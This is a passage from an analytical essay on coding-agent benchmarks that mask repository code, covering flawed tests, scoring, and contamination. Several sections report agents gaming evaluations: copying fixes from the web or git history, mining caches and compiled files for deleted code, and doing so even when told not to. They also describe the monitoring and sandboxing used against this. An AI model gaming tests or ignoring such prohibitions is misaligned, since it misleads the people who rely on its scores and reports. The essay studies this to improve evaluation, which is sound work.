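| Overview | 6 of 80 |
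| Algorithms and design | 5 of 80 |

The groups overlap because most files contained several kinds of information. Files with one to three kinds had the highest success rates, so including every kind didn't reliably help.

These differences are too small to support a ranking. Polandra and colleagues ran each combination once, and a file sometimes included information that belonged to another category. They also ran the tests without adapting them, so a correct library could fail because its functions had different names. They don't report how often this happened.

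Information about a specific obstacle can still help. DeepSeek-V3.2's overall score on ABC-Bench fell from 50.1% to 42.0% without the sample Dockerfiles and their notes. A designer is therefore probably better off checking the instruction against each test than adding general background.

### Tests tied to one implementation

For SusVibes, Zhao and colleagues had an agent check that the request justified every line of the repaired solution, but that check didn't cover the tests. Suppose a request says that a service should reject invalid orders, and the original code responds to them with the message "Bad order". The request justifies the line that sends the message, but a test that checks for those exact words will fail a service that says "Invalid order".

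Zhao and colleagues therefore recruited five software engineers to review the security tests for 200 tasks. The engineers looked for tests that checked how the original code worked instead of whether the program was secure. In the password-checking task, for example, a test might count calls to a particular internal function and so fail a program that prevented the timing attack in another way.

The engineers found that 6.5% of the security tests were tied to the original implementation. Another 44% checked the right property but might reject some unusual secure solutions. Only 49.5% fully allowed for alternative implementations. They rewrote the problematic tests and cross-checked the results, leaving 186 tasks.

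This is evidence that a test can pass every automatic check and still be too narrow. The problem is probably smaller for ordinary tests, because developers wrote the tests reviewed here to protect particular repairs. Zhao and colleagues argue that functional tests usually check behaviour more broadly. That is plausible, but they don't describe a similar review of the functional tests, of which there are about 67 per task.

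ABC-Bench avoids part of the problem by testing services through web requests, but its tests can still depend on a field or error message that the instructions don't mention.

SusVibes may also grade unfairly because its requests deliberately leave out the security requirement, although all the agents received a general reminder to follow good security practice. When the researchers also told Claude Sonnet 4 which type of weakness to avoid, the number of tasks it solved both correctly and securely rose from 22 to 28 out of 186, so the missing information explains only a small part of the failures.

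### How far the problems of SWE-bench Pro carry over

In 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. SWE-bench Pro takes its tasks from project history, so the figure isn't an estimate for benchmarks that remove working code.

Masking should prevent some of the faults that affect historical tasks, because designers can see the finished code when they write the instruction. They can still overlook a detail, and masking does not strengthen weak tests.

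ABC-Bench's published scores don't rule out a similar rate of broken tasks. Its best agent averaged 63.2%, which would be possible even if 30% of the tasks were unsolvable. Yang and colleagues could narrow down the rate with data they already have. They ran 11 models three times on every task with the same scaffold, for 33 attempts per task. Any task that an agent resolved even once has tests that a new solution can pass. They could start by inspecting the tasks that no agent resolved, although some of these may simply be hard.

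### Partial scores

FeatureBench measures the share of each task's tests that an agent passes. If Zhou and colleagues used the 0.3 threshold from their sample configuration, an agent could get credit for almost 30% of those tests without doing anything.

Suppose 25% of a task's tests pass at the start and 40% pass when the agent finishes. The reported score is 40%, but the agent has fixed only 15 of the 75 percentage points that were missing, or 20%. If b is the share that passed at the start and s is the share that passed at the end, the agent's real progress is

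(s − b) / (1 − b)

This assumes the agent didn't break any tests that already passed. The resolved rate isn't inflated in the same way, because it requires every test to pass.

Some tests may pass even if the agent does nothing. In the published results for Hatch, a tool for managing Python projects, six of the seven combinations of model and scaffold passed exactly 3.8% of the tests and resolved no tasks. A few very easy tests could also explain this. Zhou and colleagues could settle the question by publishing the share of each task's tests that pass before the agent starts.

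### Measuring both errors

Researchers could find tests that reject correct code by asking independent engineers to attempt a random sample of tasks. The engineers would receive the instruction and the repository with the code removed, but not the tests or the original code. Other engineers would then judge whether each solution followed the instruction, without knowing whether it had passed. If they approved a solution that had failed, the researchers would examine the tests it failed. Failures caused by a task's difficulty wouldn't count against the benchmark.

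The sample could be fairly small. If 10% of tasks were unfair, a random sample of 30 would miss all of them only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Ruling out a rate of 2% with similar confidence would take about 150 tasks. These figures optimistically assume that the engineers' solutions expose every unfair test in the sample, so each task should have several attempts.

Researchers could find tests that accept wrong code by breaking the original program on purpose, one requirement at a time. For the orders task, they could drop the quantity, overwrite earlier orders or return the same book for every request. If a faulty version passed, they would know which test to add. Egashira and colleagues had agents create and refine such faults automatically, and a masked benchmark already has the working code this requires. Researchers should also review a sample of the agent solutions that passed, because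 deliberate faults may differ from the mistakes agents make.

These measurements could substantially change how people interpret a score. Rearranging the earlier formula gives the true share of correct solutions:

p = (resolved rate − a) / (1 − r − a)

The best result on ABC-Bench is 63.2%. If the tests accepted 20% of wrong solutions and rejected 5% of correct ones, the agent would have correctly solved about 58% of tasks. If they accepted 5% of wrong solutions and rejected 20% of correct ones, it would have correctly solved about 78%. Nobody has published either error rate for ABC-Bench.

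## Whether agents recall or look up the removed code

In a masked-repository task, the correct code already exists, so an agent may be able to copy it instead of working it out, and a good test will accept the copy. *Contamination* means that the model saw the answer during training, while *leakage* means that the agent gets access to it while working. Either can raise a score without showing that the agent could build a feature nobody has built before.

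### Where copies of the original survive

Suppose a benchmark's designers delete the code that handles discount codes from an open-source online shop. The model may remember the deleted code, since companies train language models on large amounts of public code. The agent's working environment may also contain traces of it, such as old commits or an installed copy of the shop's software, and the complete program is still on the internet.

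Agents can also recall or look up the answers to history-derived tasks, but masking public code can make both problems worse. The answer to a historical task is one change to an older version of a program, whereas the code removed for a masked task is usually part of the current version and appears in some form in every release since developers added the feature. A model may therefore have seen that code many times in training. An agent with internet access can find it in its original place in the current release, without having to find the right pull request.

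ABC-Bench has little visible protection against agents recalling or looking up the removed code. Yang and colleagues took its tasks from 127 public repositories and published their names. The instruction for the readers' comments task also identifies the repository, because the folder where the agent must put its Dockerfile is named after the project and its GitHub owner. Agents may install libraries as they work, which normally requires a network connection. Yang and colleagues describe no limits on that connection and no check for memorised code. They worked from "snapshots" of the repositories, which may include the old commits. None of this shows that agents copied anything, but the published scores can't rule it out.

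### Leftovers from the deleted code

The clearest account of leftover traces of removed code comes from training. Cursor trained Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, partly on repositories with features removed. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an agent deleted selected features from a codebase with many tests while keeping the rest working. Composer then had to rebuild those features, and the tests determined its reward.

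As Composer improved, it found ways to recover deleted details. In one task, it worked out a function's signature (its name and inputs) from a cache left behind by a Python checking tool. In another, it reconstructed the interface of an outside library from compiled Java files. Cursor noticed both cases through automated monitoring but does not report how often this happened.

Both cases show that deleting source code doesn't delete what other tools have derived from it, such as the translated copies that compilers save and the indexes and caches that editors and checking tools save. Neither case involved recovering a whole feature. FeatureBench also gives agents the signatures that its tests use, so knowing a signature isn't unfair in itself.

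Before designers remove code from a program, they run its tests as part of the admission checks, and this may leave compiled copies of the code that an agent could look up. Designers can avoid this by running the checks in one container and preparing the agent's repository in another.

*FeatureBench* normally removes the hidden test file before the agent starts. When *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) later ran the benchmark, it also deleted the compiled versions of those tests, which might have revealed what the graders would check.

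Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AuraForge*, found that agents recovered removed code from packages installed on the same machine, outside the repository. Some of those packages belonged to the scaffold. A scaffold written in Python needs its own Python libraries, so if a benchmark removes code from one of them, installing the scaffold may add an intact copy that cleaning the repository won't remove.

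Leftover traces of the removed code matter more in training than in testing, where using them inflates one score. If a model is rewarded for using them in training, it may learn to look for them in later tasks, including benchmark tasks.

### Cursor's audit of a public benchmark

The best-known evidence on whether agents look up code on the internet or in old commits comes from SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are drawn from repositories' histories. Jain had a language model agent review the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting. The reviewing model could see the task and everything Claude did, but not whether the solution passed.

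The auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. In 57% of all runs, Opus 4.8 found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost exactly. In 9%, it found the fix among later commits that the task's designers had left in the repository.

Jain then reran the benchmark in a sealed environment without the old history or general internet access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

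The drop in score when agents can't retrieve fixes is more informative than the share of answers they retrieved. Excluding the retrieved fixes would have lowered Opus 4.8's score to about 32% (0.871 × 0.37). But it scored 73.0% when it couldn't retrieve them, so it could evidently solve many of those tasks itself and looked up the answer anyway. A high retrieval rate therefore doesn't mean that a score is mostly false. The sealed score may still be too high, because sealing an environment doesn't remove what a model remembers.

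Other models lost much less. Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain found generally smaller gaps for GPT models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark covering more programming languages, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost 1.1 to 3.8 points across settings, while Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 at its maximum. Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models retrieve answers far more often than older ones, with the GPT models as a partial exception.

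Two other papers measured the effect of later commits alone. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) found that these commits had raised the affected models' scores on SWE-bench Pro by up to 6.9%. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) removed them from 300 tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual, and none of the eight models it tested improved.

| Test | Benchmark | Model | What the researchers removed | Fall in score, in percentage points |
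|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | History and general internet access | 20.7 |
| Jain | SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | History and general internet access | 14.1 |
| Jain | SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | History and general internet access | Under 1 |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.7 | Later commits | 8.0 |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | SWE-bench Multilingual | Kimi 2.6 | Later commits | 5.0 |

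The size of these drops also depends on the prompt. Jain saw more attempts to retrieve answers when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping.

Cursor sells a coding model and prefers its own private benchmark, CursorBench, so it benefits if customers distrust public scores. But its own model had the largest fall on SWE-bench Pro, and two outside teams also found that scores dropped when they removed the answers. The general finding is therefore credible, although the auditor's 63% depends on one model's judgement, for which Jain gives no error rate.

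### Whether the finding applies to masked repositories

Bug reports in historical tasks sometimes include a pull request's number or repeat text from a public discussion, which an agent can search for. Designers of masked tasks write a new request, so searching for its wording is unlikely to find the answer.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that writing new requests and withholding old commits reduces lookups. Experts wrote new requests for 70 refactoring tasks, in which an agent reorganises code without changing what it does. The solutions came from real merged pull requests, and the agents had internet access but no old commits. The researchers found that agents had searched GitHub's file server in 4 of 210 runs, and all four of those runs failed. This rate is far below the one in Cursor's audit, although agents could have found solutions on other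 sites.

A repository with code removed usually still reveals which project it came from. For example, an agent can recognise an online shop by name, notice that its discount-code feature is missing, and realise that a complete version must exist. It can do this without the wording of any report.

Wang and colleagues, who include several of SusVibes's designers, tested whether agents working in masked repositories retrieve the original code. They ran 26 combinations of agent and model on SusVibes with the history intact and the internet available. The prompt told the agents not to retrieve the original implementation. A program flagged every run in which the agent might have done so, and a language model read each flagged run to decide whether the agent had found and used the original.

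Agents retrieved the removed code in 16% of 5,174 runs, usually from the repository's history. One model retrieved it in up to 40% of its runs. This is direct evidence that leakage affects masked tasks and that a written prohibition doesn't prevent it.

The 16% isn't comparable with Cursor's 63% because it covers many models instead of one, includes failed runs as well as successful ones, and comes from agents told not to retrieve the code. Wang and colleagues report how often agents retrieved the original code, but not how much lower the agents' scores would have been without it.

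On SusVibes, retrieval could lower an agent's security score, because the version from just before the security repair still contains the vulnerability. An agent that copied that version would pass the functional tests but fail the security tests, while an agent that copied a later version could pass both. On ABC-Bench or FeatureBench, any intact copy of the original would probably earn full marks.

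Cursor's finding therefore also applies to benchmarks that remove code. Agents retrieve the removed code when they can, and the repository's history seems to be the main route when designers leave it in place. But the SWE-bench Pro results don't show how many points an agent gained this way on ABC-Bench.

### How researchers look for memorised code

Recall is harder to detect than lookup because an agent that remembers a function may write it without searching. Researchers have mostly looked for indirect signs, such as close copies of the original code or better results on older tasks.

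Raghavendra and colleagues compared agents' successful solutions with the reference solutions. If A is the set of lines that the agent added and B is the set of lines that the reference solution added, their similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two solutions is the number of lines that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one. Identical solutions score 1, and solutions with no lines in common score 0. On refactoring tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.51 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.35. On tasks that asked agents to write tests, the averages were about 0.1.

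The researchers expected memorised solutions to cluster near 1. They concluded that agents had written their solutions independently, but added that the comparison doesn't rule out contamination.

Raghavendra and colleagues describe the overlap in refactoring as a third to half of the added lines, but this understates it. If two solutions have the same number of lines, they share 2J/(1 + J) of them, where J is their Jaccard similarity. That gives about 68% for Opus 4.6 and 52% for GPT-5.4. The overlap still isn't good evidence of memory, because refactoring often means moving existing lines, which any agent can read in the repository.

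An average score also doesn't rule out exact copies. If a third of Opus 4.6's solutions were identical to the reference and the rest scored about 0.27, the average would still be 0.51. The paper reports averages but not the spread of individual scores. An agent can benefit from memory even without reproducing the original lines. It might remember that the original stored discount codes in a separate table and checked the expiry date last, then implement that design with different code.

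The choice of repositories can affect whether agents recall the removed code. *SWE Atlas* uses projects with copyleft licences, which require people who distribute modified versions to share their code under the same terms. It argues that companies are less likely to train commercial models on such projects. This argument doesn't apply to *ABC-Bench*, which uses only repositories under the permissive MIT licence.

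For Commit0, Zhao and colleagues compared functions written by a Claude model with the originals, looking for shared sequences of ten consecutive tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes. The model either reproduced a function completely or wrote something very different, and it reproduced short functions more often. Some matches on short functions may be coincidences, because there are few sensible ways to write a three-line function.

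"Commit0: Library Generation from Scratch" argued that memory couldn't be a major factor because the model passed so few tests overall. That was reasonable in 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 6% of the tests across all 54 libraries in its first attempt. The argument is much weaker for newer models that pass many more tests, since they may also have memorised more of the code.

### Why the age of a task says little about memory

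Zhou and colleagues checked *FeatureBench* for a different sign of memorization. If models do better because they have seen the answers, they should do better on older tasks, whose code has been public for longer. The tasks date from May 2022 to September 2025. Claude Opus 4.5's results depended little on a task's date and much more on how many lines of code the model had to write.

The lack of a trend in Opus 4.5's scores is weak evidence against memory. The paper doesn't compare tasks using code from before and after the end of a model's training, which would be the most useful comparison. If nearly all of the code was in Opus 4.5's training data, its scores would show no trend even if memory helped on every task.

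The date is also when developers first added the test file. The code that the file tests may be older, or developers may have rewritten it since. If a team wrote tests in 2025 for a function that had been in the project since 2018, the task would look recent even though the function could have been in the model's training data.

Task difficulty also varies over time. Zhou and colleagues found that the pass rate changed with the amount of code required. Memory could raise scores on older tasks while some other difference lowered them. Separating these effects would require comparing old and new tasks of similar size and difficulty.

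The designers' explanation is that models have barely encountered these tasks. That may be true of the instructions, which the designers had just written, but not of the removed code. They warn that leakage could become a bigger problem as agents take part in more feature development.

A common defence against contamination is to test models on tasks created after their training. *FeatureBench* aims to do this with a pipeline that can keep producing new tasks. But a new task can remove old code, which the models may have seen in training. For the defence to work, benchmark designers would have to select features written after the models were trained.

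### Checks for recited files

*Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (Arman and Molybog, 2026) reports an experiment that resembles masking, using eleven files from SymPy, a widely used Python library for algebra. One model described each source file, and a second model rebuilt the file from that description without seeing the original. The researchers then ran the original tests and checked for word-for-word copies of the source.

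No exact copies were found. On some other widely copied files, however, the model recognised the source and refused to write it, which is a sign that it remembered the code. The absence of exact copies can mislead, because a model that avoids reproducing source code it knows may still use what it remembers to write a different version.

The test results are more informative than the copying check. The rebuilt files passed an average of 32% of their tests, and four of the eleven failed every test in every run. In a related experiment, the agent had to write a complete removed file from only a report of a problem with it, and the new file passed 8% of the tests on average. When the agent had a detailed description, the file passed 71%.

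A model that could recall these files in full should have done much better with the problem report alone. The result is good evidence that Gemini 3.5 Flash, the mid-sized model in the rebuilding experiment, could not do so. It is weaker evidence about larger models or shorter pieces of code, such as an ABC-Bench endpoint. Arman and Molybog say they can't rule out that exposure in training raised some scores.

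To limit recall, the benchmark relies partly on AI companies' efforts to keep SWE-bench Verified, the source of the eleven files, out of their training data. But a company can exclude SWE-bench Verified's problem reports and fixes and still train on SymPy's source code. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of contamination, which suggests that these efforts don't always succeed.

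### What designers can do about leakage

Designers can prevent much of the leakage, but many rely on rules that an agent can ignore. *FeatureBench* lets agents use the internet, but gives them a list of forbidden web addresses and warns them not to cheat. A program searches each run's log for signs that the agent read the source code of an installed package and flags any such run in the evaluation report.

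The warnings make the rules clear, which helps an auditor decide what counts as a violation, but the SusVibes runs showed that they don't reliably stop agents. The log search covers only certain ways of reading files in one part of the system, so it could miss a copy stored elsewhere or downloaded from the web. It could also flag an agent that only read an unrelated library's code to learn how it works. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many runs the search flagged or whether flagged runs lost credit.

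#### Removing the history

For history-derived tasks, designers can delete every commit made after the starting point. Jain, whose audit used older copies of the environments, reports that SWE-bench's maintainers have since done this. Deleting later commits isn't enough for a masked task, because commits from before the starting point also contain the removed code.

Wang and colleagues first hid only the commits that contained the reference implementation, but agents continued to exploit the rest of the history. Developers usually build a feature over many commits, so earlier versions remained available. The team then deleted the entire history and gave each agent a repository with a single commit. *Same Model, Different Harness* did the same in its *FeatureBench* runs.

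Developers use old commits to learn why a piece of code exists or which parts tend to change together. A benchmark that removes the commit history can't test whether an agent knows how to use this information. But designers can't give an agent the full history of a feature and also test whether it can write that feature without seeing the original code.

#### Restricting the network

Commit0 allowed agents to use the web for general information but blocked the libraries' original GitHub repositories. For example, an agent that had to draw a radar chart could look up how such charts work. This lets agents use the web as developers normally do, but the same source code may also be on mirror sites or in packages hosted elsewhere.

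*SWE-Chain* (2026), a benchmark of successive package upgrades, told agents not to copy the released source, disabled web search and package installation, and blocked some sites that host code or packages. Each of these barriers may catch something that another misses, but a list of blocked sites can omit sites that its designers didn't know held copies.

It is safer to block all network access and then allow only what the task needs. Jain's sealed environment allowed only downloads from package registries, which distribute software libraries. The training system in *Arctic-SWE* (2026) also allowed package downloads, through a controlled service. The paper points out that agents can change settings inside their own container, so the restriction has to be enforced in the network outside it.

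Agents that can install any package may also be able to install the removed code, because the package registry may distribute the masked library. Designers would have to exclude the masked project and its copies from the registry, or supply all the other libraries in advance. The second solution would suit *FeatureBench*, whose containers already have the required libraries. In ABC-Bench's 92 environment tasks, choosing and installing libraries is part of the work, so its designers would need a private registry that offers a normal selection of packages but leaves out the original project.

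Network restrictions still seem uncommon in related benchmarks. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) reviews tests of whether AI systems can repair security flaws and reports finding none that enforced network-level isolation.

If a benchmark fails to isolate an agent, the run should not count as a wrong answer. *RecreationWorld* (2026), which asks agents to rebuild working software, discards a run if the isolation check fails instead of lowering the model's score. It separately examines whether the model might have seen the software during training, because isolating the network can't prevent that.

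#### Auditing the transcripts

A transcript is the record of an agent's actions and their results. Auditors can read transcripts to find unanticipated routes to the removed code, as Cursor did with the leftover files. This is useful even in a sealed environment, because it can reveal gaps in the seal.

*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) combines restrictions with an audit. Its graders prohibited web retrieval and certain ways of reading the repository's history. If they couldn't disable a history tool, they searched the transcript afterwards and changed a success to a failure if the agent had used it. This rule is simple to apply, but it can also fail an agent that found nothing useful in the history. The researchers also accept that agents can't open the links in some problem reports.

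Transcript audits cannot reliably detect whether an agent remembered the removed code. If an agent writes a correct function on the first attempt, it may have remembered the function, or the function may have been easy. Auditors should therefore report the number of lookups as a minimum estimate of how often agents benefited from the original code.

### A test with public and private code

Researchers could separate lookup from memory by building matched tasks from public and private repositories. Each pair would use the same language and framework and require a similar amount of code, with tests of similar strength. The same agents would attempt every task in an open environment and in a sealed one. The scores might look like this:

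| Source of the masked code | Open environment | Sealed environment |
|---|---|---|
| Public repositories | 70% | 55% |
| Private repositories | 50% | 47% |

In this example with invented numbers, sealing the environment lowers the agent's score by three points on private code, where it had no answer to find. That drop would come from losing ordinary help, such as documentation. On public code the score drops by 15 points, so about 12 of those points would come from no longer being able to look up the original code.

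The sealed scores differ by eight points. If the public and private tasks were equally hard, that gap would estimate the benefit of having seen the public projects in training. This benefit would include general familiarity with a project as well as memory of the removed code. Human developers can have that familiarity too, and it helps when working on a well-known library, but a company couldn't expect it to help with its own private software.

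The estimate depends on how closely the private software matches the public software. Private business software may have worse documentation or more unusual rules than public libraries, which would make its tasks harder for reasons unrelated to memory. Researchers could avoid this problem by testing agents on software that a company plans to publish, then testing the same agents on the same tasks after publication in an open environment. This would measure lookup without changing the code, but it would not measure memory.

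To test for memory, designers could change a rule in the public program before masking it. For example, if the original shop program rounds discounts down to the nearest cent, they could change the program, its tests and the instruction so that discounts round up. An agent that still rounded down would probably be relying on the original, especially if it rarely made such mistakes with rules the designers had invented from the start. BackendForge's designers already rewrite the rules of existing applications for a similar reason.

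Yang and colleagues could rerun ABC-Bench's existing tasks with the history removed and a private package registry, then compare each agent's result on each task with its result in the open environment. They could also check the transcripts they already have for visits to the original repositories. Tasks built from private code need more care, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can see every file the agent reads. Unless the company agrees not to train on those files, its next model may have been trained on the tasks.

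## What the scores show about autonomous software engineering

Unfair tests and copied code can distort a benchmark score. Even without these problems, a score only measures how one model performs with one scaffold, under particular limits, on one kind of task. The ABC-Bench results are detailed enough to estimate how much some of these conditions affect the score.

### ABC-Bench's results

Yang and colleagues tested 11 models with the OpenHands scaffold. Each model attempted all 224 tasks three times, for a total of 672 attempts. In some model names below, the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

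| Model | Released | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 50.1% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | July 2025 | 43.1% |
| Nex-N1-671B | November 2025 | 42.1% |
| GLM 4.7 | December 2025 | 40.1% |
| Nex-N1-32B | November 2025 | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | July 2025 | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 25.0% |
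| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 8.3% |

These models were recent when Yang and colleagues released the first version of their paper in January 2026, but the July version adds no newer ones. The scores therefore describe the agents of 2025. Later models score much higher on similar benchmarks, so 63.2% is a poor guide to what agents can do now.

The paper gives the top score a margin of ±1.9 points. That matches the standard error for 672 independent attempts, but the agent attempted each task three times, so the attempts aren't independent. If an agent always got the same result on all three, the margin would be about 3.2 points. The true margin is probably between the two. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 13-point lead is too large to be luck, but the 0.7-point gap between DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 is too small to show which is better.

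Scores for single languages are much less certain. The benchmark has only four Rust tasks, all using the same framework. Seven of the 11 models solved none of them, and Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of a "distinct capability gap" in less common or more complex languages. But a model that could solve 30% of all Rust tasks would fail four randomly chosen ones about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). GPT-5's leading Rust score of 41.7% is five successes in 12 attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 33.3% is four.

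Scores on such small groups of tasks can mislead. On the ten Python tasks, GPT-5 scored 30.0% and the small Qwen3-8B scored 26.7%, a difference of one success in 30 attempts. The C# result is more reliable because there are 43 tasks and even the best model solved only 46.5% of them. The C# tasks seem harder than most, though the cause could be the projects rather than the language.

### Where GPT-5 lost its points

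In 92 of the tasks, the agent also has to write the Dockerfile that builds and starts the service. For these, Yang and colleagues report how often the service started and how often it then passed the functional tests. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts that succeeded overall:

| Model | Service started | Passed the tests once started | Succeeded overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3% | 80.3% | 62.1% |
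| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.3% | 88.4% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 61.6% | 66.0% | 40.7% |
| GPT-5 | 39.3% | 82.9% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.7% | 81.8% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2% | 35.3% | 7.5% |

In 100 attempts, GPT-5 would fail to start the service about 61 times and fail the functional tests about seven times, so it lost most of its points before its endpoints were tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would fail to start the service about 23 times and fail the tests about 15 times.

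Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved about 64% of the other 132 tasks, where the designers supply a working environment, and GPT-5 solved about 61%. These are estimates based on the figures above and the overall scores. Nearly all of the 14-point gap between the two models comes from the environment tasks, so a company that already has working Dockerfiles might find little difference between the models.

The middle column covers only the projects that each model managed to start, which are probably the simpler ones, so GPT-5's slightly higher score there does not show that it writes endpoints as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen3-8B, the weakest model in the benchmark, passed 81.8% of the time once its service was running, more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5. It started so few services that only easy projects are likely to have reached the second stage. GPT-5 also started fewer services than Claude Sonnet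 4.5, and might not keep its 82.9% if it started as many.

GPT-5's trouble with Dockerfiles is odd, because GPT-5 wrote a working environment for all of these 92 projects when it constructed the benchmark. Selection explains part of this, since projects that it couldn't get running never became tasks. Feedback may explain another part, since the construction agent could build the container, start the service and correct its mistakes. It's unclear from the paper whether a tested agent can do the same before it submits.

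The paper's breakdown of errors also locates GPT-5's problem outside the endpoints' logic. It sorts 107 of GPT-5's failures into six types:

- 30 syntax errors, in code or configuration files;
- 30 logic errors, in which the service runs but behaves wrongly;
- 19 missing files or directories;
- 16 missing libraries;
- 8 failures to compile;
- 4 others.

Logic errors make up 28% of this total, compared with 30% of Qwen3-8B's failures and 39% of Qwen3-Coder-480B's. These shares don't support the paper's claim that the strongest models fail mainly at "complex business logic". Qwen3-8B's distinctive weakness was missing files, which caused 76 of its 203 failures.

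### How much belongs to the set-up

Yang and colleagues ran two of the models with three scaffolds. OpenHands and Claude Code are full-featured coding agents, while mini-SWE-agent is deliberately minimal.

| Scaffold | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 50.1% | 49.4% |
| Claude Code | 42.7% | 34.5% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 37.5% | 18.2% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 tie with the OpenHands scaffold, but DeepSeek-V3.2 is 19 points ahead with mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5 would look weak in an evaluation that used only mini-SWE-agent, where it scores 31 points lower than with OpenHands. That drop is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the main results.

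Newer models' scores still depend on the scaffold. Endor Labs, a software security company, ran GPT-5.5 on its extended version of SusVibes and measured 87.2% functional correctness in Cursor's agent and 61.5% in OpenAI's Codex.

The number of turns an agent is allowed can change which model ranks higher. With 25 turns, Qwen3-Coder-480B solved 34.4% of ABC-Bench's tasks and DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 21.4%. With 100 turns, DeepSeek-V3.2 led 50.1% to 43.1%. Qwen3-Coder-480B gained almost nothing after 50 turns, while DeepSeek-V3.2 was still improving at 100.

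When Yang and colleagues removed the sample Dockerfiles and notes, DeepSeek-V3.2's overall score fell by 8.1 points. Only the 92 environment tasks include those hints, so its success rate on these tasks fell by an estimated 20 points or slightly less, from about 43% to 23%.

In the last experiment, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B further on transcripts of coding agents at work, which show how to explore a project, run commands and respond to errors. Qwen3-8B rose from 8.3% to 13.9%, and Qwen3-32B, which is four times the size, rose from 8.9% to 33.8%. The larger model evidently had abilities that it couldn't use as an agent before this training. Its original score was a fair measure of how well it worked in OpenHands, but understated its programming ability.

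#### Do longer runs cause success?

Across the 11 models, those that took more turns on average tended to solve a larger share of tasks, with a correlation of 0.87. Qwen3-8B typically stopped after about ten turns, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged more than 60. Yang and colleagues call the ability to sustain long interactions a "prerequisite" for high performance.

The correlation is across models, which differ in much more than run length. A capable model can keep making progress for 60 turns because it interprets error messages correctly, while a weak one may end its run after ten by wrongly declaring the task finished. In that case, ability causes both the long runs and the successes. Making Qwen3-8B continue for another 50 turns might not help it. Within a single model, longer runs could even be associated with failure, since an agent may finish easy tasks quickly and spend many turns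 on the ones it fails.

The experiment with turn limits is better evidence because it changed the limit and kept the model the same. It shows that cutting runs short can cause failure, most clearly for DeepSeek-V3.2. But more turns don't always help, since Qwen3-Coder-480B did slightly worse with 100 turns than with 75.

### FeatureBench: 11.0% against 74.4%

Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 74.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked subset of SWE-bench, but Zhou and colleagues found that it resolved only 11.0% of the tasks in FeatureBench. GPT-5.1-Codex did best on FeatureBench, with 12.5%.

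The gap is not explained by the benchmarks using different projects. When Zhou and colleagues counted only tasks from repositories that both benchmarks use, Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 5.2%, even less than on the full benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro resolved none of these tasks, though it had resolved 74.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

Size is a more likely cause. An average FeatureBench solution inside an existing repository has 29 functions, compared with three in SWE-bench, and must pass about seven times as many fail-to-pass tests. But most SWE-bench tasks are bug fixes, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the kind of work. FeatureBench leaves out small features, so the 11.0% score applies only to large ones.

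All-or-nothing scoring makes large tasks even harder. An agent that passed each test with an independent probability of 96.5% would pass all 63 tests only about 11% of the time (0.965⁶³). An 11% score could therefore come from an agent that passes almost every test.

With Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 43.3% of the fail-to-pass tests in an average task. The tasks it resolved account for 11 points of that average, so it passed about 36% of the tests in the average unresolved task. Most of its failures were probably not near misses, but they may still have been fixable, because one undefined name can make dozens of tests fail. Test counts alone don't show whether a developer would need five minutes or two days to finish the job.

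These scores quickly became outdated. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues added results for newer models on the 30-task Lite set. With OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 14 tasks (46.7%), compared with six for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.5 resolved eight.

The Lite set seems to be easier than the full benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5 resolved 20% of the Lite tasks, but 10.5% of the full benchmark with OpenHands. Claude Opus 4.7 would probably score well below its Lite result of 46.7% on all 200 tasks. Still, it solved more than twice as many Lite tasks as Opus 4.5, so the conclusion on Zhou and colleagues' project page that agents are "still far from stable real-world feature shipping" applies mainly to the models of 2025.

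The new results also show that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look like no progress followed by a sudden jump in the resolved rate. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, the share of tests passed rose from 67.2% to 69.5%, but the number of resolved tasks stayed at six. From 4.6 to 4.7, the share of tests passed rose by less than nine points, while the number of resolved tasks more than doubled.

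### What someone else has already decided

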